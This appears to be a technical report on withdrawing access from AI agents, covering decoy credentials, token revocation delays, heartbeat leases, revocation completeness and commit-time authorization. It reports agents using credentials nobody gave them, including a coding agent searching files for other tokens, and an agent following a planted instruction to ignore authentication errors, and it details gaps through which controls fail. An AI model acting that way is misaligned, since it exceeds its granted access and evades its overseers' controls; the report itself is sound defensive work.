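A decoy credential is a fake key placed where an intruder is likely to find it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so its use should be much stronger evidence of an intrusion than unusual behaviour is. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested this in November 2026 with language-model agents attacking a mock records service. When an agent used the decoy, the gateway in front of the service refused all the agent's requests for 15 minutes.

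In one run with five attacking agents, three used a decoy key that the gateway had served them. The gateway revoked each agent's access when it first used the key, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving it. Most of that delay was probably the time the agents took to use the key, not the gateway's reaction time. The gateway then denied 58 further requests from the three, while the other agents kept their access. In a separate test, the gateway refused an attacker's otherwise valid token within 303 milliseconds of a login to a decoy server, and a legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests.

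In another run, the gateway revoked a legitimate agent. The agent's instructions contained the correct key, but it used the decoy, which it found on a debugging page. This was a false alarm because the agent wasn't hostile, but it had used a credential that nobody gave it. Anthropic describes similar behaviour outside the laboratory, in a coding agent that met a login error and began searching files for other tokens. Suspending an agent briefly is a sensible response to such behaviour, whereas revoking it permanently would mean assuming an attack.

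Ghifiardi ran each multi-agent set-up once, using small models and one artificial service, so the results give no reliable false-alarm rate for a company. They also don't show that revocation prevented a theft, because in the run with the three revoked agents, every attempt to export records went to an address that did not exist, so the attempts would have failed anyway.

### Who may revoke, and who may restore

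At common law, a principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) can revoke the agent's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes writing a similar "kill switch" into contracts for AI agents that does not depend wholly on the agent's cooperation. The accounts-payable agent ultimately acts for the company, so the company has to decide which employees can revoke its authority.

An analyst should be able to stop the agent working on their behalf, and the owner of a payment system should be able to block any agent from that system. The security team needs authority over all agents. Monitoring software can have the power to suspend an agent briefly, but a person should decide whether to make the suspension permanent.

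Restoring access should require more authority than suspending it, because a mistaken suspension usually does less harm than letting a hijacked agent resume. In Valente and Zalewski's design, a user can lift some containments by passing a challenge. For others, the security team may interview the user and their manager before lifting them.

The agent should have no control over when its access is withdrawn or how much is withdrawn. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), for example, an engineer maintains the list of actions that need permission.

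### Using revocation to halt a business

If any suspicious email suspends the accounts-payable agent, an outsider can stop the company's payments by sending one every morning. This works even if the emails wouldn't deceive the agent, because they only have to set off the detector.

Checking that alerts are genuine solves part of the problem. Ghifiardi's gateway rejected alerts that lacked a valid signature, were repeated, or were more than 30 seconds old. But the alert caused by a hostile email would be genuine, so these checks would not stop the attack. The company should quarantine the email and block payments to the supplier it names, while the agent continues with other invoices. An attacker could still delay payments to that supplier, but not to every supplier.

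The company can also limit how many agents an automatic rule may suspend in an hour without human approval. The system should alert someone immediately when a rule reaches that limit, because the detector may be faulty or many agents may be under attack. Someone with a stolen administrator account could also cut off many agents at once, so revoking every agent's access should require two people, while one person can stop a single agent.

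### When the decision service is down

A system fails closed if it refuses requests when it cannot get a decision, and fails open if it allows them. Tallam recommends failing closed by default. Failing closed protects data and money, but it can make an outage very costly.

On 12 June 2025, a policy change containing blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the service that checks requests to Google Cloud. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished bypassing the faulty check within 40. But one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the effects lasted about seven hours and reached companies including OpenAI and Shopify.

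The internet company Cloudflare was also affected. Its Access product, which controls logins to companies' applications, fails closed if it cannot retrieve a policy or a user's identity. Cloudflare (2025) reports that every identity-based login through Access failed during the incident.

Google responded by promising to make its checking service fail open. That is sensible for usage quotas, where a missed check may only let a customer exceed a limit for a while. But it would be dangerous for payments, because an attacker who crashed the decision service would also disable every revocation that depended on it.

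Microsoft's *resilience defaults* are a compromise. If Microsoft's main identity service fails, a backup refuses new sessions but can extend existing ones using information from when they began. It still refuses users whose tokens have been revoked. However, it cannot check whether a user's role or risk level has changed since the session started. Administrators can turn off these extensions for sensitive applications, but a policy meant for one group may then lock out everyone, because the backup cannot check who belongs to the group.

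If the decision service fails, the accounts-payable agent could keep reading invoices for a few minutes under its last valid decision, unless someone has revoked its access. Payments should fail closed. An outage at 11:00 probably wouldn't delay any supplier's payment, but one at 16:50 could push payments to the next day's batch, except urgent ones that staff sent through the emergency route.

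## Getting a revocation to every system

When the security team withdraws the accounts-payable agent's access at 10:21, the identity provider records the change at once, but other systems may keep accepting the agent's tokens. The revocation delay is the time from the decision to revoke until the last system stops accepting the agent's actions, so it depends on the slowest system. If the mail server refuses the agent within a second but the payment server takes an hour, the agent can queue payments for that hour.

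### What OAuth revocation promises

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the OAuth standard for revoking tokens, defines a web address at the authorization server where a program can submit a token it no longer needs, for instance because its user has logged out. Servers that follow the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but revoking access tokens is only recommended. If a server can't revoke access tokens, an agent's current one keeps working until it expires, even after the refresh token has been revoked.

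The standard is designed for a cooperative program. The server checks that the token belongs to the program handing it in, so the security team cannot use this address to cancel the agent's token. The team instead needs an administrator's function in the identity provider, and the standard does not define one. A success reply also guarantees fairly little, because the server sends the same reply if the token was already invalid, and Lodderstedt and colleagues accept that a cancellation may reach some servers later than others. They forbid the program to use the token after a success reply, but a hijacked agent may do so anyway.

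Much of the delay arises because many access tokens are self-contained. The payment server can check such a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server, so cancelling the token in the authorization server's database doesn't stop the payment server from accepting it. The alternative is a reference number that the payment server has to look up each time. Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote that revoking a self-contained token immediately would need some exchange between the two servers, which nobody had yet standardised.

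### Four ways to learn that a token is no longer valid

Expiry needs no message. The authorization server stops renewing the agent's access, and the agent's current token runs out. This works even when the network is down, as long as the payment server's clock is right.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a protocol in which the payment server sends a token to the authorization server that issued it, which replies with `active` set to true or false. If the payment server checks the token this way on every call, a revocation takes effect at the next call. But every call then waits for the authorization server and fails if that server is down. The payment server may store the reply for a while to reduce the load, though Richer warns that a revoked token can still work during that time. Highly sensitive systems can skip storing replies, which seems right for payments.

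A status list covers many tokens at once. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) assigns each token a position in a long row of bits, where 0 means valid and 1 means invalid. The issuer compresses, signs and publishes the row. The payment server periodically downloads the list and looks up the agent's token in its own copy. For a million tokens with 1% revoked, the compressed row takes 13.7 kilobytes, whereas a compressed list of the revoked tokens' identifiers would take about 158 kilobytes. With two bits per token, the issuer can also mark a token as suspended, which suits a temporary measure like the one at 10:21. The IETF has approved the design, and its editors were preparing it for publication in November 2026.

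Each list can specify how soon servers should check for a new version and when the current one expires, after which no server may rely on it. Within those limits, the payment server's operator decides how often to download the list. If the server downloaded the list at 10:20 and does so every five minutes, it will accept the agent's token until 10:25.

With pushed events, the issuer sends the payment server a message as soon as something changes. This is fast and uses almost no resources between changes. But if the message gets lost, the payment server keeps accepting the token until it expires, and nothing on that server indicates a problem.

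### How many calls a delay allows

Suppose the agent makes one call every two seconds, and the security team revokes its access at a random moment in the life of its current token. If the token lasts *L* seconds, the time left is *L*/2 on average and *L* at most. The number of further calls is therefore

*L* / 4 on average, and *L* / 2 at most

The table applies this to two token lifetimes and adds the other methods. It assumes that the issuer acts immediately and that every message arrives.

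| Method | Further calls on average | Further calls at most | Load from 10,000 such agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 900 | 1,800 | About 3 renewals a second |
| 5-minute token | 75 | 150 | About 33 renewals a second |
| Status list, refreshed every minute | 15 | 30 | One download a minute for each server that checks tokens |
| Pushed event that takes 10 seconds | 5 | 5 | One message to each receiver per revocation |
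| Introspection on every call | 0 | 0 | 5,000 queries a second |

Shortening the token from an hour to five minutes removes more than 90% of the further calls, and 33 renewals a second is a modest load for a large identity provider. Reliability may be the bigger problem. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* reports that the company tried shorter tokens and found that they made its services less pleasant and less reliable without eliminating the risks. The unpleasantness matters less when the user is an agent, but an agent working from 10:00 to 17:00 would have to renew a five-minute token more than 80 times, and any of those renewals can fail.

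The number of calls is also a poor measure of harm. Five calls could be five payments of 4,900 euros, each within the coalition's limit. South suggests restricting a credential to a fixed number of operations, because time limits work poorly for fast agents. If a token allows twenty payments, the agent cannot use it to make a twenty-first, even if the revocation arrives late. The servers that accept the token would need to share a count of the payments made with it, or the company could issue a separate token for each server.

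### Shared Signals and the session-revoked event

There is now a standard for the exchange between servers that OAuth lacked in 2013. On 2 September 2025 the OpenID Foundation approved three final specifications for sending security events between organisations and services. One of them, the Shared Signals Framework, defines how the events are delivered. Another, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines events about changes to a session, a user or a device.

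According to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page, a transmitter sends the events and a receiver accepts them. The transmitter is typically an identity provider, and the receiver is a service that relies on it. The receiver requests a stream, a standing arrangement that covers certain types of event. The transmitter signs each event so the receiver can verify its source. With push delivery, the transmitter sends an event as soon as it occurs. With polling, the receiver checks for waiting events at intervals, so the delay also depends on how often it checks.

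*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of event for "human or robotic users". The session-revoked event reports that a session has ended. Other events suit milder responses. A risk-level-change event reports that a user, device or session now carries low, medium or high risk, and a token-claims-change event could report to the payment server that the agent's role is now read-only. None of the eight is specific to a task or a grant. To withdraw permission for only today's invoice task, a company would have to give the task its own session or express the withdrawal as a change to the token's claims.

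#### The 10:21 revocation as an event

Suppose the company's identity provider is the transmitter and the payment server has a receiver that accepts pushed events. The 10:21 revocation could then go as follows:

1. At 10:21:00 the security team ends the agent's session in the identity provider.
2. The identity provider creates and signs a session-revoked event.
3. At 10:21:02 it sends the event to the payment server's receiver.
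4. The receiver checks the signature, stores the event and replies with code 202, which means "accepted".
5. The receiver tells the gateways in front of the payment system to refuse the session.
6. At 10:21:10 the agent tries to queue a payment, and a gateway refuses it with code 401.

The event in step 2 contains these fields, among others:

- `iss` and `aud`: the identity provider that issued the event and the receiver it is for
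- `jti`: a unique identifier for this message
- `sub_id`: the session that has ended
- `event_timestamp`: 10:21:00, when the session ended
- `iat`: 10:21:02, when the identity provider created the message
- `reason_admin`: a reason for administrators to read, such as "suspicious change of bank details"

A company can compare the two times to measure part of its own revocation delay. In Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's sample events, the message is created 168 seconds after the revocation it reports. These numbers are only illustrative, but an agent making one call every two seconds could make 84 calls in a gap that long, before the message was sent.

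The `sub_id` field determines which sessions a revocation event applies to. If it gives a combination such as a user and a device instead of one session, the event applies to every matching session, which may include the analyst's own.

The agent's side can also subscribe to these events. In Ganesan's design, the component that holds the agent's keys destroys those keys when it receives the event. Since the agent's tokens work only with those keys, this should stop the agent even at a server that missed the event. Destroying the keys this way would not help if an attacker had also cut that component off from the network.

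#### The 2026 interoperability profile

Two products can follow these specifications and still fail to work together, because the specifications leave many choices open. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a July 2026 draft, narrows those choices. Products must use push or polling, sign events with a specified algorithm and put only one event in each message. A session-revoked event must include a reason for administrators. A receiver must also be able to request a test event to check whether the stream still works.

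A company buying such a product should still ask which of the profile's uses it supports. The profile describes three (ending sessions, reporting changed credentials and reporting changes in a device's compliance), and a compliant product has to support only one, so it may do nothing with a session-revoked event. A stream defaults to polling if the receiver does not choose a delivery method when setting it up, so a company that expected a ten-second push may receive events later than it planned for.

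The profile also limits which subjects every product can be expected to recognise. Tulshibagwale and colleagues require products to support email addresses and account identifiers tied to an issuer. They require support for a more general kind of identifier, which could stand for a single session, only in test events. Products that meet just this minimum can identify an account but perhaps not one of its sessions, which is another reason to give each running copy of an agent its own account.

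#### Asking another server to revoke

Some of the agent's tokens may come from authorization servers that the company does not run, such as an outside document-checking service's. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for an identity provider or a security tool to ask such a server to revoke all of a user's tokens. The server must revoke the refresh tokens and make the user sign in again before it issues new ones. Revoking access tokens is optional, for the same reason as in 2013.

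The server's reply, code 204, means only that revocation has begun. When revocation has finished, the server may send a session-revoked event to whoever made the request. A security team needs to know that revocation has finished before it tells anyone that the agent has stopped. But a request covers everything the user has authorized, which is much too broad a response to one suspicious email. Someone who stole the credentials for making these requests could also log out a whole workforce. Parecki therefore recommends giving those credentials no other powers and restricting which users they cover. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, and Parecki's latest draft expired in August 2026.

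### Microsoft's documented delays

Microsoft runs a large deployment of this approach between Entra ID, its identity service, and products such as Exchange and Teams. It released a preview in October 2020 and made the service generally available in January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). Microsoft's documentation gives these delays:

| Change | Time until it takes effect |
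|---|---|
| The user moves to a network address that the company does not allow | Immediate |
| An administrator disables the account or revokes its refresh tokens, or someone changes the password | Near real time as a goal, but up to 15 minutes |
| An administrator changes an access policy or a group's membership | Up to a day, or two hours for some policy changes |
| An administrator re-enables an account soon after disabling it | Typically 15 minutes in SharePoint and Teams, and 35 to 40 in Exchange |

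An agent that makes a call every two seconds can make 450 more calls in 15 minutes and 43,200 in a day. A security team that removes an agent from the payments group may not realize that the change could take until the next morning to apply. Microsoft advises administrators to revoke the user's sessions when such a change must apply immediately. The last row matters after a false alarm, because the agent's work stays interrupted for a while after the team restores its access.

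Fast revocation also does not cover guest accounts, and SharePoint does not react to reports that a user has become high-risk. Collab365 Spaces' *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft can cut off a disabled, deleted or high-risk service principal (an account that a program uses) within minutes. This applies to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach mail and files, and only to supported programs that declare they can handle being refused. It could stop the accounts-payable agent from reading mail, but a payment system from another vendor would have its own delay.

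Software that takes part in this scheme receives tokens that last up to 28 hours instead of the usual hour or so. Microsoft argues that this makes applications more stable without weakening security, because sessions now end mainly in response to events rather than when a token expires. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) objects that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. The objection is reasonable for agents because they can make many calls before a token expires. If an event gets lost, an agent limited to 1,800 calls an hour could make up to 50,400 more calls with a 28-hour token, compared with 1,800 with a one-hour token. Companies cannot easily combine fast events with short tokens, since Microsoft ignores the token lifetimes they set for these sessions.

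### When silence ends access

A pushed event has to arrive before it can stop anything, whereas a lease ends access unless someone renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for computers that keep local copies of shared files. The file server guarantees that a computer's copy will stay valid for a short term. Before changing the file, the server sends the computer a request to give up its lease. If the server gets no reply, it waits for the term to run out, so a crashed computer can delay the change by no more than one term.

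A short-lived access token is a kind of lease, but renewing it requires a connection to the authorization server. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, adapts the idea so that the server receiving a request can check the renewal without contacting anyone. The design has a parent, which may be a supervising agent or a trusted service, and agents that work under it. With the recommended settings, it works like this:

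1. Every ten seconds the parent signs a heartbeat, a small message containing the number of the current ten-second period, and distributes it to its agents.
2. An agent attaches a recent heartbeat to each request and signs the request with its own key.
3. The receiving server checks both signatures and refuses any heartbeat that is more than 30 seconds old. It needs only the parent's public key and a clock.
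4. To revoke access, the parent stops sending heartbeats.

The longest revocation delay is

*W* + *Δ* + *ε*

where *W* is the maximum age of a heartbeat (30 seconds), *Δ* is the interval between heartbeats (10 seconds) and *ε* is the largest error in the clocks. With accurate clocks the delay is at most 40 seconds, or 20 calls by the accounts-payable agent. A test measured 39.2.

Deochake also tried the design on five agents running GPT-4o-mini, configured for a 20-second limit. After he shut down the program supervising them, agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more calls in 45 seconds, and their tokens had almost an hour left. Agents with heartbeats made 48 more calls in 12 seconds and then none. In another test, an agent followed a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue. It tried ten more calls, but the server refused them all. Deochake reports an overall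 90-fold improvement over one-hour tokens. The improvement over five-minute tokens would be about sevenfold, which is still useful.

When servers end access because heartbeats stop arriving, a fault can cut off an agent whose access nobody revoked. In a simulation where the network lost 10% of heartbeats, servers wrongly refused 0.15% of legitimate requests, and at 30% loss they refused 1.24%. The rates are low because an agent can miss several heartbeats in a row before its last one becomes too old. If the parent itself fails, however, every agent under it stops within 40 seconds. That is acceptable for payments that are not due until 17:00, but it would be unsuitable for a customer helpline.

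A server whose clock is 30 seconds behind accepts old heartbeats for up to 70 seconds, and one whose clock is more than 30 seconds ahead refuses legitimate requests. An attacker who steals the parent's signing key can make heartbeats indefinitely, so the company still has to tell every server to stop trusting that key.

Stopping one of a parent's agents is less secure than stopping all of them. The parent stops sending the heartbeat to that agent, but its other agents all still receive the same heartbeat, so the excluded agent could get a copy from one of them and keep working. Giving each agent a separate heartbeat key would prevent this but require more messages.

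### Why a receipt does not complete a revocation

In the 10:21 example, the receiver replied with code 202 in step 4 and told the gateways to refuse the agent in step 5. If step 5 fails, the identity provider's log still shows a successful delivery. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, study this gap and divide a revocation into six stages:

- C0: the issuer records the revocation.
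- C1: the transmitter puts a signed event in its queue.
- C2: the receiver acknowledges the event, or accepts it when polling.
- C3: the receiver verifies the event and stores it.
- C4: every gateway concerned blocks the agent and returns a receipt.
- C5: no forbidden effect occurs through any of those gateways during a stated period.

Their outcome contract counts a revocation as complete only if C0 holds and both C4 and C5 hold for every gateway. The evidence for C5 has to come from the system where the effect would appear, such as the payment database, because a gateway that failed to block a call may also report it wrongly. (Payments already in the batch are a separate problem.)

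Records up to C3 cannot establish that a revocation is complete. Two revocations can have identical records up to that point, even if every gateway blocks the agent in the first and one gateway in the second never gets the instruction and lets a payment through. Anyone who sees only those records has to give both revocations the same verdict, so a verdict of "complete" would be wrong for the second.

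#### What the tests found

Liu and colleagues built the second case on 16 cloud machines. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, pushed signed session-revoked events to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways and left everything else running. That receiver still replied with code 202 and stored the event. Of the 225 calls made after the revocation, 112 went to the four disconnected gateways, which allowed them all, and each call changed a file or a database. The other four gateways refused every call they received. When the researchers removed the block, all eight gateways refused every call. The results were the same in all 30 repetitions and in 30 more on a second set of machines.

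About half the calls got through because of how the researchers divided them between the two receivers, so that share doesn't measure how often this failure happens in companies. The experiment does show that an ordinary fault in one internal connection can leave half the gateways open while both receivers report success.

The researchers also tested an agent that could react to refusals, using GPT-4.1-mini on ten file and database tasks, each run twice under each condition. They revoked the agent's session after its first tool call. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 further calls over the 20 runs, all of which failed. When the revocation did not reach the gateways, it made 344 further calls, which caused 145 changes. Refusals therefore also reduced the number of calls the agent attempted. The agent rarely finished its tasks correctly (4 of 60 runs, counting those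 without a revocation), so the numbers may differ for a more capable agent.

Polling does not automatically repair a failed push. In a separate test, a receiver that polled for events obtained the revocation, and its gateway enforced it. But once a receiver acknowledges a pushed event, the transmitter no longer holds it for delivery, so later polling would not retrieve it. Liu and colleagues recommend tying any repair to missing gateway receipts, or letting gateways read revocations from an independent source.

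A simulation with 1,000 gateways compared ten ways of distributing revocations. With messages withheld from 20% of the gateways, only two kinds of approach met all the researchers' limits on completeness, wrongly refused calls, evidence and traffic. One combined pushed events with independent repair, in which gateways got missing events from each other or from a public log. It let through 0.9 calls per gateway after a revocation. The other relied on regular polling of a signed log and let through about 50, but needed fewer messages. With messages withheld from half the gateways, the repair method exceeded the traffic limit. Heartbeats failed even at 20% because they used too many messages and leave no record that a gateway has enforced a revocation. The simulation used simplified models of the products, so it is better evidence about the trade-offs than about which product to buy.

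#### Keeping track of completion

Liu and colleagues also wrote a monitor that collects the evidence and applies the contract. Given a fixed list of gateways and expected calls and a fixed period, it reports that the revocation is complete, that some gateways have not enforced it, that evidence is missing, or that a forbidden call got through. A late receipt cannot erase a violation. Only one of the eight test cases was a complete revocation. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly classified the other seven as complete, a rule that stopped at C4 made five such mistakes, and the full contract made none. The researchers designed these cases around the contract, so its perfect score is unsurprising. The simpler rules' mistakes are more informative because many systems report success at C2 or C3.

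The monitor covers only the gateways on its list. If a developer set up a tool server with its own copy of the agent's credentials and the server was later forgotten, the monitor can report a complete revocation while that server still works. The monitor also cannot confirm C5 until the stated period ends, so it cannot give the security team a final answer at 10:21, but it can show within seconds which gateways have returned receipts.

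For the accounts-payable agent, the most important receipt comes from the gateway in front of the payment system. If it has not arrived within about 30 seconds, the team should block the agent's network route to the payment system or disable its account there directly. Resending the event may not help, because the receiver may already have it.

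## Stopping an action already under way

The 4,200 euro payment that the agent queued at 10:15 will still go out at 17:00, even if every gateway starts refusing the agent's requests within seconds of 10:21. Revoking the agent's token blocks only new requests, and the batch does not check the token again.

The payment is an in-flight action, which means the system has permitted and started it, but it has not reached its commit point. The commit point is the last moment at which a system can withhold the effect, in this case 17:00, when the payment system sends the batch to the bank. The check-to-effect gap is the time between the check and the commit point. It lasts six hours and 45 minutes for this payment, but may last only a few milliseconds for a tool that deletes a file. The agent queued the payment before the hostile email arrived, so it may be legitimate, but the security team should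 be able to decide whether it is legitimate before the money leaves.

### What can change in the gap

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, describes an agent that validates a file or web page and then acts on a stale copy after the original has changed. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The survey found only two papers devoted to the problem. The earlier one, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), presents 66 tasks that test for it and evaluates three countermeasures: rewriting the prompt, monitoring whether the outside state has changed, and merging the check and the use into one tool call. All three together reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%.

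An agent can also lose its authority while nothing else changes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release. The owner then withdraws the only approval, but the release and its destination have not changed, so a check that compares versions passes and the service delivers the release. The same problem arises with the 4,200 euro payment if the invoice is genuine and the supplier's details are unchanged, because only the agent's authority has been withdrawn.

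An approved action can become invalid without any revocation if other agents use up the resources the approval depended on. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, simulated 256 purchases by agents that shared budgets and stock. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checked the team's budget and the stock before each purchase took effect. It completed about 72 purchases per run, but about 13 of them were no longer valid when they took effect. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, protected the relevant records from the time of the check until the purchase took effect. It completed about 71 purchases, all of them valid. Peng and Wu deliberately sent half the purchases to teams and items under heavy demand, so ordinary companies would probably see fewer invalid purchases. The result still shows that preventing invalid purchases need not reduce the amount of useful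 work.

### Commit-time authorization

In a proposal first published in July 2026 and revised in November, Santos-Grueiro recommends checking authority at the commit point, in the same indivisible step that makes the effect happen. An earlier check can still save time by refusing requests that are sure to fail, but it cannot replace the check at the commit point. For that check, the service needs up to five kinds of evidence.

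| Evidence | What it has to establish | For the payment at 17:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact effect. | The task grant for today's invoices still stands. |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval are still true. | The supplier's bank details are the ones that the approval assumed. |
| Dependency | Any work that had to come first is complete. | The sub-agent has finished checking the invoice. |
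| Binding | The request matches what the approval covers. | The supplier, account and amount are the same. |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled the route by which the action arrived. | The copy of the agent that started at 10:00 is not under suspension. |

The payment fails the check in the first row if the security team withdraws the task grant at 10:21, or the check in the last row if the team suspends the running copy instead. A company can leave out the premise, dependency or eligibility check where it is irrelevant, but every policy must require a grant and a binding.

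A justification is one set of such evidence. In symbols, a justification *J* is valid in situation *x* when

Valid(*x*, *J*) = Shape(*J*) ∧ Trusted(*J*) ∧ Coherent(*J*) ∧ Live(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current(*P*) ∧ Ready(*O*) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible(*e*)

where ∧ means "and", *c* is the exact effect, and *g*, *P*, *O*, *b* and *e* are the grant, premises, dependencies, binding and eligibility. The situation *x* consists of *c* and the current state of all the records. The last five conditions correspond to the rows of the table. Shape means that *J* contains every kind of evidence the policy requires. Trusted means that each piece comes from a service entitled to issue it, so the agent cannot vouch for itself. Coherent means that every piece names the same justification.

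The service may apply the effect if

there is a *J* among the available justifications such that Valid(*x*, *J*)

Commit-time authorization lets an action proceed if it has at least one valid justification. If a finance manager has separately approved the same 4,200 euro payment, it can go ahead even though the agent's own grant is no longer valid. This is more selective than an epoch check, which would refuse any approval that carries the old epoch number, but it requires the company to collect and maintain much more evidence.

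### An approval that nobody gave

To show why the coherence condition is necessary, Santos-Grueiro uses the example of an agent trying to change the status of ticket 42 in a support system.

1. When the ticket is at version 7, someone gives approval 3 for the change.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8.
3. Someone gives approval 4 for the change at version 8.
4. The person who gave approval 4 withdraws it. Nobody withdraws approval 3.

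| | Is the approval live? | Does it match version 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it was for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |
| One piece of evidence from each | Yes, from approval 3 | Yes, from approval 4 |

A service that checks the two columns separately finds a live approval and a matching version, and changes the ticket. Both are genuine and current, but nobody now approves the change at version 8. The service should have checked that a single justification met every requirement, rather than allowing different justifications to meet different requirements.

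A service that mixes evidence from different approvals could also send money to a fraudster. Suppose one manager approves a payment, and the supplier's record then changes to show a new bank account. A second manager approves payment to the new account, phones the supplier, learns that the change is fraudulent and withdraws the approval. The service could then combine the first manager's approval, which is still live, with the second manager's confirmation of the new record, and pay the fraudster.

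Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove that every accepted justification contains a live approval given at the current version. The proof assumes that the policy requires a premise, the issuing services are honest and no two justifications share an identifier. If a service wrongly attaches version 8 to approval 3, the check will not catch the mistake. Santos-Grueiro showed the mixing of evidence only in constructed cases, and none of the product failures below is an example of it.

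### Failures in released products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in three agent products: OpenClaw, Claude Code and the coding tool Cursor. In five, an approval remained in effect after the facts behind it had changed. For example, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after a person approved it. In another case, which closely resembles the payment waiting for 17:00, OpenClaw carried out a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy.

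In the other 12, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the approval did not cover what the product did. One product showed the approver a command without all of its arguments. Another treated approval for one folder as permission to work in a different one. These products needed to tie each approval more closely to the action. Faster revocation would not have helped, since nobody had a reason to revoke the approval.

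Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro selected only cases that involved an approval or a similar permission, so the numbers do not measure how common each failure is. The advisories do show that both kinds occur in released software. Each vendor's fix checks one fact, so it repairs the known flaw, but other flaws must be found separately.

A company may not notice such failures, because the task can appear to succeed. Santos-Grueiro ran three retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work, and withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change. Without a check at the commit point, agents made the change in 13 of 15 runs. All 13 runs received full credit because the benchmark scores only the final state of the database.

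### Enforcing the rule in LangChain

LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause before a tool call and ask a person to approve it. The person sees the records as they were when the model requested the call, and LangChain runs the approved call without checking the records again. Santos-Grueiro added a check before the tool runs and another inside the database transaction that writes the change.

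Five models worked on ticket tasks in which an approval or a ticket changed partway through. In 23 runs without the new checks, LangChain applied 28 writes that were no longer authorized. The new checks refused all 28 in matching runs. The models could not have prevented these writes by being more careful, because LangChain did not call them between the change and the write. Across all 120 runs with the checks, the checks allowed all 62 writes that had a current approval and refused the other 69.

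Users would probably consider some of those refusals unnecessary. Each approval applied to one version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had not read led to 16 refusals. In a separate test, evidence limited to the relevant facts avoided this problem and allowed all nine harmless cases, while a counter covering the whole service refused all nine. For supplier payments, a new bank account should invalidate the approval, but a new phone number should not.

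CommitGate, the system that selects a valid justification, made the initial check 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds slower than a simpler checker that received the same evidence. Adding commit-time checks to a system that has none would cause a longer delay. The complete process, including contacting two services and writing the change, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is negligible for a payment that waits until 17:00.

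### When two services share the decision

The check is simplest when one database holds both the approval and the record to be changed, because a single transaction can check the approval and change the record. Often the approval and the record are in different services. Santos-Grueiro tested this arrangement with an approval service and a ticket service, running each combination of defence and case 15 times. The table shows whether the change went through after someone withdrew the approval.

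| Defence | Withdrawn before the last check | Withdrawn after the last check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Applied | Applied |
| The ticket service compares the ticket's version | Applied | Applied |
| The agent's software checks both services again | Refused | Applied |
| A separate step checks both services before the write | Refused | Applied |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

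A reservation is a single-use permit for one exact effect, with an expiry time. The approval service issues it, and the ticket service uses it up in the same transaction that writes the change. If someone withdraws the approval before the reservation exists, the approval service does not issue one.

However, a reservation can outlive the approval behind it. In a simulated case, the approval service issued a reservation at time 10 that expired at 12. The owner revoked the approval at 11, but the ticket service still accepted the reservation until 12. The longest possible delay between issue and use is

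*τ* + 2*ε*

where *τ* is the reservation's lifetime and *ε* is the largest error in either service's clock. With a ten-second lifetime and clocks accurate to a millisecond, this is 10.002 seconds. The payment system should therefore request its reservation just before 17:00. A reservation issued at 10:15 to last all day would recreate the original problem.

Reservations also work poorly when many agents change the same record. When sixteen workers tried to update the same ticket, only one succeeded, because its update changed the ticket's version and the other fifteen needed new approval.

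The repeated checks in the middle of the table are more useful than their results suggest. Santos-Grueiro timed the second withdrawal to fall between the check and the write, so the test does not measure how often a withdrawal would fall there by chance. If the payment system checks approvals again one second before it sends the batch, the gap shrinks from 24,300 seconds to one, and a revocation at a random moment of the afternoon will almost certainly take effect in time. The remaining second matters more if an attacker can delay the write or choose when to act.

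Peng and Wu use reservations differently, to hold money or stock while a person considers a request. The reserved money is still available when the person approves, but no other agent can use it in the meantime. Without a reservation, the system has to check the budget again after approval, and may refuse the request because another agent has spent the money. A company might reserve budget for a payment that will get an answer within minutes, and recheck the budget after approval for one that may wait until the next day.

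### When "stop" does not stop the run

Some actions are still inside the agent's own software when someone decides to stop them. The frameworks that run agents offer controls for this: they can pause for approval, cancel a run or end it after a set time. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these controls stop actions from taking effect. The tests used small fixed programs instead of language models, so any failure came from the framework. Khan judged them against a contract with four clauses:

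- Approval: while a run waits for a decision, none of the actions under control takes effect.
- Rejection: an action that a person has rejected never takes effect.
- Resumption: when a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
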